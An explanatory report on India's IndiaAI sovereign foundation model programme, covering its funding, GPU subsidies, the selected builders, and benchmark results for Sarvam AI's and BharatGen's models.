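# India's sovereign foundation model programme: Sarvam AI, BharatGen and the other selected builders

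## What did the Indian government ask for, whom did it choose and what does it pay?

Through its sovereign foundation model programme, India's central government is trying to get Indian companies and universities to build their own large AI models. It picks the builders and pays part of their computing bills. The programme opened with a call for proposals on 30 January 2025, and by July 2026 it covered 20 proposals. The best-known builders are Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a public consortium led from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay.

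A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that reads and writes text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. A small language model has far fewer parameters than an LLM and usually serves a narrower purpose. Developers count training data and usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token, so it needs less computation than a model of the same size that uses all of them. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Both training and inference need GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for others to download and run.

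Officials use "sovereign" for a model that Indians build, run and govern within the country, though people disagree about how much of this a model needs to qualify. Language is a large part of the case for such models, since India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages. A lakh is one hundred thousand and a crore is ten million, so ₹100 crore is ₹1 billion, or about $12 million.

### The mission and the call

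The money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, already included investment in Indian foundation models and a plan for at least 10,000 GPUs. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through a unit called IndiaAI. The budget also covers datasets, training courses, start-up finance and AI safety work, among other things.

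MeitY issued its call ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that Indian AI leaders were encouraged that DeepSeek had built a leading model for far less than its international competitors spent. R1 may well have sped up the call, but the plan was already under way, since MeitY had invited GPU providers to tender in August 2024.

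The call, whose English text the Malayalam newspaper Janmabhumi printed, invited start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose a large language model, a small one, or a large multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. Applicants had to train the model on Indian data and show what it would do for fields such as healthcare, education, agriculture, climate and government. Teams already partway through building a model could also apply. Each proposal needed team profiles, a project plan with architecture and dated milestones, a budget, and a data plan stating how much data the applicant already held and whether it wanted IndiaAI's help finding more.

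The launch release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), lists seven criteria: the team's capability, its approach and strategy, timelines and milestones, use cases, ethical compliance, scalability and sustainability, and financial viability. MeitY attached no weights to them, so outsiders cannot tell how reviewers balanced one against another, such as a strong team against a low budget.

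Builders keep the intellectual property in their models, and the government gets a perpetual licence to use them for public purposes. The printed text does not require builders to publish their weights. They must follow the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and the Information Technology Act when handling data, and commit to fairness, reducing bias, security and unspecified "ethical AI guidelines". The text does not require them to test a model for dangerous capabilities or let an outside body examine it before release, although the minister announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute on the same day.

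The lack of a stated open-release requirement soon drew a complaint. A week after Sarvam's selection, The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* quoted a critic who pointed out that DeepSeek had given away a model built with private money. Sarvam then said it would open-source the models it builds under the mission. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*, IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, said the other government-sponsored LLMs would also be public. Individual funding agreements may impose stricter terms, but these later promises are the only public commitments to openness.

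### The selections

IndiaAI planned to review proposals in monthly batches, first come, first served. A panel of its experts would judge each batch within a month and invite shortlisted applicants to present in detail, according to IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*. The call would close after six months, or sooner if enough good proposals came in.

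IndiaAI had received 67 proposals by 15 February 2025, 22 of them for large models, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Business Standard's *Got 67 proposals to build Indian AI foundation models* (2025). IndiaAI extended the deadline for the third batch to 30 April and had received 506 proposals by then, according to its *Building India's Foundational AI Models*.

The government chose Sarvam on 26 April 2025, four days before that deadline. A first-come rule allows this, but it meant the government chose its lead builder before it had seen all the applicants. It added three more start-ups, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI, on 30 May, and eight more builders, including BharatGen, in September. By then the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had changed his emphasis. He told Business Standard that large general-purpose models would still have a place but that he now preferred small models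 for particular sectors, such as law, manufacturing or materials science.

The names in the table come from a list covering the first two phases by the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's publicity office. The aims of the first four builders come from MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). BharatGen's aim comes from PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), and Avataar's from a reply Vaishnaw gave in Parliament in July 2026.

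| Builder | Selected | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | April 2025 | Open-source LLM with 120 billion parameters, for government and public services |
| Soket AI | May 2025 | Open-source model with 120 billion parameters for India's languages, aimed at defence, healthcare and education |
| Gnani.ai | May 2025 | Voice model with 14 billion parameters for real-time speech in several languages |
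| Gan AI | May 2025 | Multilingual model with 70 billion parameters for text-to-speech |
| BharatGen | September 2025 | Foundation and multimodal models, from billions to trillions of parameters |
| Avataar AI | September 2025 | Video generation |
| Zenteiq, GenLoop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra Makers Lab | September 2025 | Various; the minister's stated preference in this round was for smaller, sector-specific models |

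The July 2026 reply brought the total to 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, as the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 12 refers to models, unlike the 12 builders of 2025, which were organisations. That report names only Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen and Avataar, so it does not identify the newcomers. ANI's August report, also titled *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), describes the same 12 as large multimodal models.

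### How the subsidy works

The GPUs belong to private companies. In the August 2024 tender, cloud and data-centre firms offered GPUs at fixed hourly prices. Nineteen firms applied and ten qualified. The lowest bid set the price for each type of GPU, and other firms could join only by matching it. MeitY repeated the tender process, and the pool grew from about 18,000 GPUs in January 2025 to 34,333 in May and more than 38,000 by early 2026.

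A builder, researcher or government office that wants some of these chips applies through IndiaAI's online compute portal. According to Business Standard, IndiaAI checks the applicant's eligibility and the hours and subsidy requested, and large requests get an additional review. IndiaAI pays up to 40% of the provider's charges, called the "bill of materials", and the user pays the rest. MeitY set that limit in January 2025.

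In the January 2025 tender, the lowest price for a six-month booking of the Nvidia H100 SXM, a chip that companies use to train large models, was ₹139 an hour. A 40% subsidy brings that down to about ₹83. MeitY's price list gives a market price of ₹400.50 for the same booking, which would mean the tender lowered the price far more than the subsidy did, but that market price looks high. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites a ministry comparison with global prices of $2.3 to $3 an hour, or roughly ₹200 to ₹260. Officials also often quote a rate of about ₹65 an hour, but the website veda.ng went through the tender tables and found that this rate fits entry-level chips and is well below the price of an H100.

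Sarvam's allocation is the best documented. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* reproduces portal data listing 4,096 H100 SXM chips from Yotta Data Services under the name of Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, leaving Sarvam to pay about ₹148 crore. Outlook Business reports that the booking ran for six months, and the bill is consistent with that. Running 4,096 chips continuously for half a year uses about 1.79 crore GPU hours, which would cost ₹249 crore at ₹139 an hour, within about 1% of the recorded bill.

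At that point IndiaAI had allocated only 4,423 GPUs and ₹111.85 crore in subsidies to everyone, so Sarvam had nearly nine-tenths of the money.

### Forty per cent, or something else?

Other accounts of the government's share differ. In mid-2025 an unnamed person "directly familiar with the development" said that foundation-model builders were getting a 100% subsidy and that the 40% rate was for inference and other work. Inc42 and Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* repeated the claim from the news site Moneycontrol. In February 2026 PIB's *India AI Stack* gave a third figure of up to 25% of compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity. Later that month PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) put Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore.

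After rounding, that last number equals Sarvam's entire bill. Either the government paid for everything, as the unnamed source said it would, or a PIB writer mistook the value of the computing for the value of the subsidy. The second explanation seems more likely, because the portal data, the closest thing to a ledger, list the bill and the subsidy in separate columns, and press accounts from 2026 still describe a 40% share. The 25% figure would come to about ₹62 crore for Sarvam, which matches no figure in its case.

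So ₹98.68 crore is the best figure for what the state committed to Sarvam's training run. Only the agreement itself could rule out further help with the other 60%. Sarvam's rate may not apply to the other builders, since a public consortium like BharatGen may well be on different terms.

### The state's stake in Sarvam

Under the call, builders would first receive grants or computing credits as they met milestones, and IndiaAI might later invest more money in return for shares, on terms both sides agreed. By June 2025 the ministry was considering asking for shares in return for the GPUs as well. *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table* (Das, 2025) reported that founders of three shortlisted start-ups spoke of stakes of 2–4%.

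Sarvam issued compulsorily convertible debentures to the government in return for subsidised computing. These are loans that must later convert into shares, so the company never repays them in cash, and the two sides can put off valuing the company until outside investors set a price. In June 2026 Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*, citing the Economic Times, reported that the debentures would probably convert during Sarvam's $300 million funding round and give the state a 1–2% stake.

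HCLTech's investment in the same round helps show whether that return is fair. The IT company paid $150 million for 10.46% of Sarvam, according to Business Standard, or a little over $14 million per percentage point. At that price, the 40% subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (around $11 million) would buy less than 1%, and the full ₹246.71 crore would buy nearly 2%. Only the larger stake falls within the reported range of 1–2%. The subsidy could reach that range if the debentures convert at a discount to HCLTech's price, which is common with such instruments because the holder invested early.

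It is unclear whether the debentures have converted. Free Press Journal described the conversion as still to come, and in August 2026 veda.ng listed both the contracts and any resulting stake as unverified. The government's 1–2% is therefore best treated as an expected holding.

### Where the money has gone

The news site ThePrint published the fullest breakdown, based on 304 approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan summarise its main results in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* Of ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidy, ₹1,058 crore, or 83%, went to foundation-model builders through only 16 approvals. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows received ₹10.14 crore, or 0.8%, with some individual awards of ₹18.

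In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) similarly found that over 85% of subsidies, which then totalled more than ₹1,100 crore, had gone to Indian generative models. IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users* showed a subsidy total of ₹1,325.87 crore in May 2026, more than ThePrint counted five months later. Cancelled or revised approvals could explain the drop, but that is a guess.

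Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore is now less than 8% of the committed total. BharatGen has the largest award, ₹988.6 crore according to a press release in The Tribune, *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs 988.6 Crore under IndiaAI Mission*. ThePrint's total for all builders can't include the whole of that award, because BharatGen's and Sarvam's awards together exceed it.

Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2026 that the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU hours for 237 projects. Sarvam's six months alone come to about 179 lakh hours, almost twice as many. Dividing the portal's subsidy total by 93.18 lakh hours also gives a subsidy of roughly ₹1,420 an hour, ten times the full hourly price of an H100. The 93.18 lakh figure must either count something narrower than all the hours sanctioned or be a mistake, so it is best not to rely on it.

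Committed subsidy also differs from money actually paid out. The mission spent ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's reading of the budget papers. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that estimate to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. According to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore in total by 9 February 2026, nearly two years into the mission. That is 3.9% of the five-year outlay.

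Many of the chips also seem to have been idle. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418. The newspaper's source was a letter from IndiaAI to the providers, and MeitY had not published the figures as of August 2026.

In September 2025, industry sources told Business Standard that the government wanted to double the mission's outlay in stages (*Push for more AI funds*). A senior official denied it and said that a substantial part of the original sum was still unspent. The Economic Times has since reported a separate proposal for a frontier AI fund of ₹20,000 crore, nearly twice the mission's total outlay.

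## What has Sarvam AI built, and how good are its models?

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in 2023. Both had been associated with AI4Bharat, a lab at IIT Madras that Kumar co-founded and that builds open datasets and models for Indian languages. Raghavan had also spent years working on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Sarvam's early investors included the venture capital firm Peak XV Partners. The price HCLTech paid for its stake in the 2026 funding round implies a valuation of about $1.43 billion, close to the $1.5 billion that news reports usually give.

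When the government selected Sarvam in April 2025, the company promised a model within six months. Press reports described a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights were not expected to be open. Sarvam announced two models, with 105 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 18 February 2026, according to *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*. The listing on AIKosh, the government's repository of models and datasets, is dated 6 March. Sarvam was nearly four months late, but the larger model was 50% bigger than first reported, and anyone could download it. It still fell a little short of MeitY's stated aim of 120 billion parameters.

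### The earlier models

Sarvam-1, released in October 2024, had 2 billion parameters and covered ten Indian languages. ICAI's *Sarvam-1*, a summary from India's accountancy institute, reports that the model runs 4 to 6 times as fast as Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of this speed advantage is expected, since those models have at least four times as many parameters.

Sarvam-M followed on 23 May 2025, a month after the government selected Sarvam. It had 24 billion parameters and was an open model from the French company Mistral that Sarvam had trained further for Indian languages, mathematics and coding. NVIDIA (2025) lists its architecture as Mistral-Small. The reception was poor. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that developers had downloaded it only 23 times in two days, though that is weak evidence about its quality. The more serious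 complaint was that Sarvam had used a foreign base just after the government chose it to build a model from scratch, although Sarvam-M was a separate project. Sarvam has since withdrawn it from its paid service.

### How the 105B model works

Sarvam trained the 30B and 105B models from scratch in India, on GPUs subsidised by the mission. The 105B model is a mixture of experts with about 10.3 billion active parameters. According to Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-105b-fp8*, each expert layer has 128 small sub-networks called experts. A router scores them for each token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. If the router kept sending tokens to the same few experts, the others would learn little, so Sarvam adjusts the scores to spread tokens more evenly.

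The model also uses multi-head latent attention. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and these take up more memory as the text gets longer. Multi-head latent attention compresses these results, so long documents need less memory. The model can take in up to 128,000 tokens at once.

DeepSeek published this attention method and the same way of balancing experts in 2024. "From scratch" therefore refers to the parameters, which Sarvam trained itself, and not to the design. The US chipmaker NVIDIA says its engineers also helped build the models, using its training software.

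A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers work best on English and break words in many Indian scripts into more tokens, so the same sentence takes longer to process and costs more. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, Sarvam AI's main technical account, describes a tokenizer optimised for all 22 of India's scheduled languages and their 12 scripts. The company measures the tokenizer's efficiency by the average number of tokens per word and reports the largest reductions in languages with little online text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

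The 105B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens of code, web text, specialised knowledge, mathematics and multilingual material, much of it synthetic (written by other models). The 30B model was trained on 16 trillion. Sarvam says that a "substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages but gives no percentage, a serious omission for a project justified mainly by language. Sarvam also advertises strong performance in 22 languages, but its developer documentation lists only ten plus English.

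After this pre-training, Sarvam trained the model on worked answers to difficult prompts and on recordings of software agents using tools. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training shifts it towards the attempts that score above the group's average. Sarvam scored answers with automatic checks where possible, such as running the code, and with written rubrics otherwise. It left out the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and reports no sign that this made training unstable.

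The licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Sarvam has not released the training data, so outsiders can't reproduce the model.

### How much computing did it take?

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token: two to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For the 105B model that gives

6 × (10.3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (12 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations.

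The 30B model has 2.4 billion active parameters, so training it on 16 trillion tokens took about another 2.3 × 10²³ operations. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 was built, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than four times as many as Sarvam's 105B model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over 13 times the 105B model's total.

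These figures are small compared with the computing Sarvam booked. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers often get about 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the two pre-training runs combined need about 6.8 lakh GPU hours, or about a week on 4,096 chips. The six-month booking came to about 179 lakh GPU hours. Even at half that efficiency, the two runs would have used less than a tenth of the booked hours.

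The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic data, small-scale experiments and failed runs, which could account for much of the difference. Sarvam has published no breakdown. In Business Today's *Sarvam AI can train competitive models* (2026), Kumar says his company trained useful models with a "significantly lower amount of resources". How to read this depends on which costs are counted. At ₹139 an hour, the two runs would cost only ₹9–19 crore, but the whole booking cost ₹247 crore.

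### The February results and an outside test

Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open models of about the same size. It scored about the same as them on knowledge and science questions, higher on Tau2, which tests multi-step customer-service tasks, and lower than two of the three on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. Artificial Analysis ran independent tests and published the results in April as *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The last row of the table shows Artificial Analysis's overall score, and the other rows show Sarvam's figures.

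| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (China) | gpt-oss-120B (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Tau2 (customer-service tasks) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 18 | 23 | 33 |

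On Sarvam's own tests, its 105B model is about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but it gets little more than half that model's score on the independent index from Artificial Analysis. It was especially weak at hard coding tasks in a computer terminal, completing 1.5% of them, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. It also scored −60 on a factual test that penalises wrong answers, because it usually guessed at questions it could not answer. Sarvam's table includes neither kind of test. Artificial Analysis did confirm Sarvam's claim that the 105B model beats GLM-4.5-Air on agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps with tools. On the index, the 30B model scored 12, against 22 for Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model of similar size. The 105B and 30B models were both well ahead of Sarvam-M, which scored 8.

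Sarvam also compared the 105B model with larger ones from 2025. By Sarvam's own figures, it beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of nine tests, mostly in mathematics and agentic work, and lost on the other four. That supports Kumar's claim at the launch that it was better than Gemini Flash on "many benchmarks", though Gemini 2.5 Flash was already an old model by then.

### The November version

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an update with the same total and active parameter counts. The company places it among "Flash-Lite" models, which are small, cheap models for high-volume work. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that its average score on eight benchmarks for conversational agents is 73.9. That is almost level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google (74.0) and well ahead of GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI (66.3). The benchmarks cover instruction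 following, chat, tool use and Indian languages. According to the model card, these are internal tests.

The February version averaged only 42.6 on the same tests, according to a Taiwanese news report, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). It scored 30.1 for Indian languages, compared with 79.1 for the new version, which is a large improvement if outsiders can reproduce it. The low February score also raises doubts about Sarvam's earlier publicity, which called that model "state-of-the-art" in Indian languages.

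The new version costs ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. Press coverage compared a price of $0.15 with $0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Some reports treated the $0.15 as a conversion of the ₹25, which is closer to $0.28. The $0.15 is consistent with a blended price of ₹13.75, based on three input tokens for every output token. Sarvam AI's developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists the ₹10 and ₹25 rates as introductory prices that run until the end of 2026, so the fivefold price advantage may not last.

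Sarvam also published a 65-gigabyte compressed copy that fits on one Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. A bank or ministry could run it in its own building without sending data to an outside company, which may matter more to such customers than a few points on a benchmark.

### How does it compare in Indian languages?

For its own test in early 2026, Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and wrote them in both native and Latin script. It used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. The 105B model won 90% of comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. But a win rate depends heavily on the models it was compared with, and translated prompts may not reflect what Indians actually ask. Gemini 3 may also be a poor judge of languages with little text online.

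Other Indian developers choose different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language benchmark had become a common standard. Sarvam reported results on one such test, MILU, for its 30B model but not for its 105B model.

Outside comparisons are more useful. The broadest is *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026). It covers a later version of the 105B model than February's, but not the November release. Its science questions include Indian-language versions of GPQA Diamond and India's engineering entrance exam. In the other two columns, judges rated writing quality and whether responses used the right language and script.

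| Model | Science questions | Language quality | Right language and script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (October version) | 72.5 | 3.34 | 79.7 |
| Sarvam 30B | 59.7 | 2.51 | 64.7 |
| Gnani.ai's 30B model | 64.4 | 1.87 | 25.0 |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | 84.4 | 3.96 | 75.8 |
| Google Gemma 4 26B | 79.8 | 3.93 | 71.1 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 88.2 | 2.43 | 48.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 30B | 58.5 | 2.49 | 30.0 |

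Sarvam's model is the best at answering in the right language and script, and it writes far better than Nvidia's. But both of Google's open models beat it on science and language quality. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, is about a quarter of the size of Sarvam's model and uses only around 4 billion parameters per token, so less computation per answer can't explain why Sarvam's model does worse.

*VakyArth* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tests whether models understand what a speaker means in context, in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 31B answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Sarvam 105B answered 77%. Gemma scored 0.81 and Sarvam 0.66 on translation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

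*IndicDBBench* (2026) measures how much worse models get at turning a question into a database query when the question is in an Indian language instead of English. Sarvam 105B got 20% right in English and 13% on average in the five Indian languages. Its drop of 7.0 percentage points was about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5) and far smaller than that of the older Gemma 3 27B (18.6). But this is weak evidence that Indian training data helped, because Sarvam's model started from a low score and lost about a third of its correct answers.

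On this evidence, Sarvam's special training has given its models an advantage in keeping to the user's language and script, but not in the quality of their answers. The foreign models in these tests are mostly small or mid-sized, and the largest American models are probably further ahead. Sarvam's own comparison suggests that the November version may have caught up with Gemma 4 31B, but this has yet to be tested independently.

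Sarvam also makes Saaras, which turns speech into text; Bulbul, which turns text into speech; and Sarvam Vision, which reads documents. Speech may be its stronger field. In *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), Saaras v3 and Gemini 3 Flash both got 14.5% of words wrong in Hindi and had nearly the same error rates in Bengali and Gujarati. Saaras did better in Assamese (19.1% against 23.2%) and much better in Konkani (57.3% against 80.9%), although the Konkani test used only about eleven minutes of audio.

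### What has Sarvam disclosed about safety?

The model card for the 105B covers the architecture, benchmarks and instructions for running the model, but not safety testing. The longer technical account has one paragraph on safety training. Sarvam wrote a list of general and India-specific risks and an internal specification of how the model should behave. It used automated attacks to find prompts that got past the model's safeguards, then trained the model on safe replies to them. The account gives no results, so readers can't tell how often the finished model refuses dangerous requests or whether its safeguards work as well in Tamil as in English. It also doesn't mention tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. As the previous section described, the call for proposals included no request for any of this information. It would still be useful for a model with open weights, since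 users can remove the safety training and Sarvam can't recall downloaded copies.

The only outside evidence is on Sarvam-M, which has been withdrawn. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) ranked it first of five older open models, with an average of 74.4%, just ahead of Gemma 2 27B at 72.1%. It resisted 80% of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But most scores in that test are multiples of ten or twenty, which suggests that each category had only five or ten questions, so one different answer could have changed the ranking.

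### Public customers and the trillion-parameter plan

Sarvam's best-known public customer is the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar. In March 2025, before the mission selected Sarvam, UIDAI announced that it would use the company's technology for voice services, fraud alerts and support in several languages. Sarvam's system would run on UIDAI's own servers, cut off from outside networks, to keep residents' data there. The states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha have signed agreements with Sarvam to build AI computing centres. These deals show demand for an Indian supplier, but there are no public figures for how many people the UIDAI service reaches or how well it works.

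Sarvam also uses the 30B to run Samvaad, its platform for automated phone and chat agents, and the 105B to run Indus, its assistant. Interest on AIKosh, the government's repository, has been modest. The page for Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026) showed 764 downloads by 1 December 2026, nine months after release, though many developers would get the model from Hugging Face, a much larger site.

In July 2026 Sarvam announced a much bigger model, with more than a trillion parameters. The company plans to train it from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what global rivals do, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Sarvam had not released it by the start of December. In late November, Sarvam still described the 105B as its most capable model in its documentation. Faisal's *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026) reports that Kumar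 promised vision, speech and edge models for the following two weeks.

The number of chips required should not by itself prevent Sarvam from training a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K2, a Chinese model of that size, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% efficiency, 4,096 H100s could do that in roughly three weeks. Sarvam would still need enough good training data, a cluster that runs reliably at that scale, and the money to serve a model about ten times as large at a fifth of its rivals' prices.

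## What have BharatGen and the other selected builders produced?

BharatGen began as a public research project several months before the government's call for proposals. According to the Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen*, a technology hub at IIT Bombay runs it with six partners: the IITs in Madras, Kanpur, Hyderabad and Mandi, IIIT Hyderabad and the management school IIM Indore. IIT Bombay professor Ganesh Ramakrishnan leads the academic team. The department provided the first funding in 2024 and promised models that the public could use freely, so BharatGen, unlike a start-up, did not need to find investors or customers first.

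BharatGen has since become more like a company. It has a chief executive, Rishi Bal, who argues for smaller models. In November 2026 it appointed eight advisers, including the head of the National Stock Exchange and two retired deputy chiefs of the army and navy. According to Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, the advisers cannot approve or block decisions. BharatGen's ₹988.6 crore award from the IndiaAI Mission, about ten times Sarvam's subsidy, is for models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The largest language model it has released so far has 17 billion.

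### Param-1

BharatGen's first language model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and works in English and Hindi. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar et al., 2025) describes it as designed for India's linguistic diversity from the start, and reports that a quarter of its training text is in Indian languages, compared with 0.01% for Meta's Llama.

The detailed figures show a higher share, but all of it is Hindi. The first training phase used 3.48 trillion tokens of English and 1.52 trillion of Hindi, which is 30% Hindi. Two shorter phases, of 2 trillion and 0.5 trillion tokens, were half Hindi, which brings the overall share to about 37%. The Hindi came from scanned books, web pages and translations of English text. The team removed code and mathematics, and sorted documents by language to keep out text that mixes Hindi and English. Excluding mixed text is odd, because the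 paper cites Indians' habit of mixing languages as a reason for building the model.

BharatGen also designed a tokenizer for Indian scripts. The team trained it in rounds, and after each round measured the tokens per word in each language. A language whose words broke into many pieces got more text in the next round:

new share = (1 − μ) × old share + μ × target share

A language's target share rises with its distance from the best score, and μ sets how far the mix moves in each round. The resulting tokenizer uses an average of 1.43 tokens per Hindi word and 2.67 per Malayalam word, compared with 2.65 and 16 for Llama's. But BharatGen trained Param-1 with an Nvidia tokenizer instead. The two Nvidia tokenizers in the paper's comparison use 1.77 and 1.97 tokens per Hindi word, so Param-1 probably uses at least 24% more tokens for Hindi than it would have with BharatGen's own tokenizer.

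The paper compares Param-1 with five models of similar size. MMLU tests general knowledge, MILU uses questions from Indian exams, and SANSKRITI uses English questions about Indian culture.

| Model | MMLU (English) | MMLU (Hindi) | MILU (Hindi) | SANSKRITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param-1 2.9B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 30.2 | 60.2 |
| Sarvam-1 2B | 47.7 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 52.6 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 3B | 66.0 | 40.4 | 33.6 | 69.7 |
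| Meta Llama 3.2 3B | 54.8 | 37.5 | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| Google Gemma 2 2B | 52.6 | 35.8 | 29.2 | 69.8 |
| IBM Granite 3.1 2B | 61.8 | 30.6 | 26.1 | 61.0 |

Param-1 comes last in English, fourth on Hindi MMLU and Indian culture, and second on MILU, where every model scores only a little better than guessing. The paper's text gives different numbers and a more favourable account. For example, it reports a score of 48.3 for Param-1 on Hindi MILU and states that the model beat Sarvam-1 on Hindi MMLU.

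The paper's scores for Param-1 on the Hindi version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are almost certainly a mistake. They are 71.4 and 73.4, exactly the same as the model's scores on the English version, while no other model in the paper gets above 44 in Hindi. BharatGen's later and much larger model, Param2, scores only 49.6 in Hindi.

Param-1's best result is in Hindi writing. In a test judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 3.88 for grammar, meaning and relevance, compared with 3.06 for Sarvam-1 and less than 2.4 for Llama and Gemma.

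### Does diversity have to be built in from the start?

The paper's central claim is that developers must include diverse languages in pretraining, because later fine-tuning can't make up for their absence. This probably matters because a model learns most of its vocabulary and facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning uses far less text.

Testing the claim would require two models of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text, one with Hindi throughout and the other with English first and Hindi at the end. Pundalik and colleagues did not run this experiment. Their comparison models differ from Param-1 in size, training data and method, so any of these could explain a gap in scores. The Hindi writing scores fit the claim, but the knowledge scores don't, since Qwen beats Param-1 on them in Hindi without having been designed for India. A model trained on one Indian language also can't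 show much about how to serve 22.

Param-1 depended on foreign models too. BharatGen used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to generate practice questions and answers from Indian texts, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen to filter out low-quality ones.

### Param2

In February 2026, BharatGen released Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. It covers English and all 22 scheduled languages. Each token goes to 6 of 64 experts, plus two shared ones. The shared experts are meant to help knowledge transfer between languages, according to BharatGen's model card, *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*. The model can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam's 105B model, though BharatGen promised a version with a longer context.

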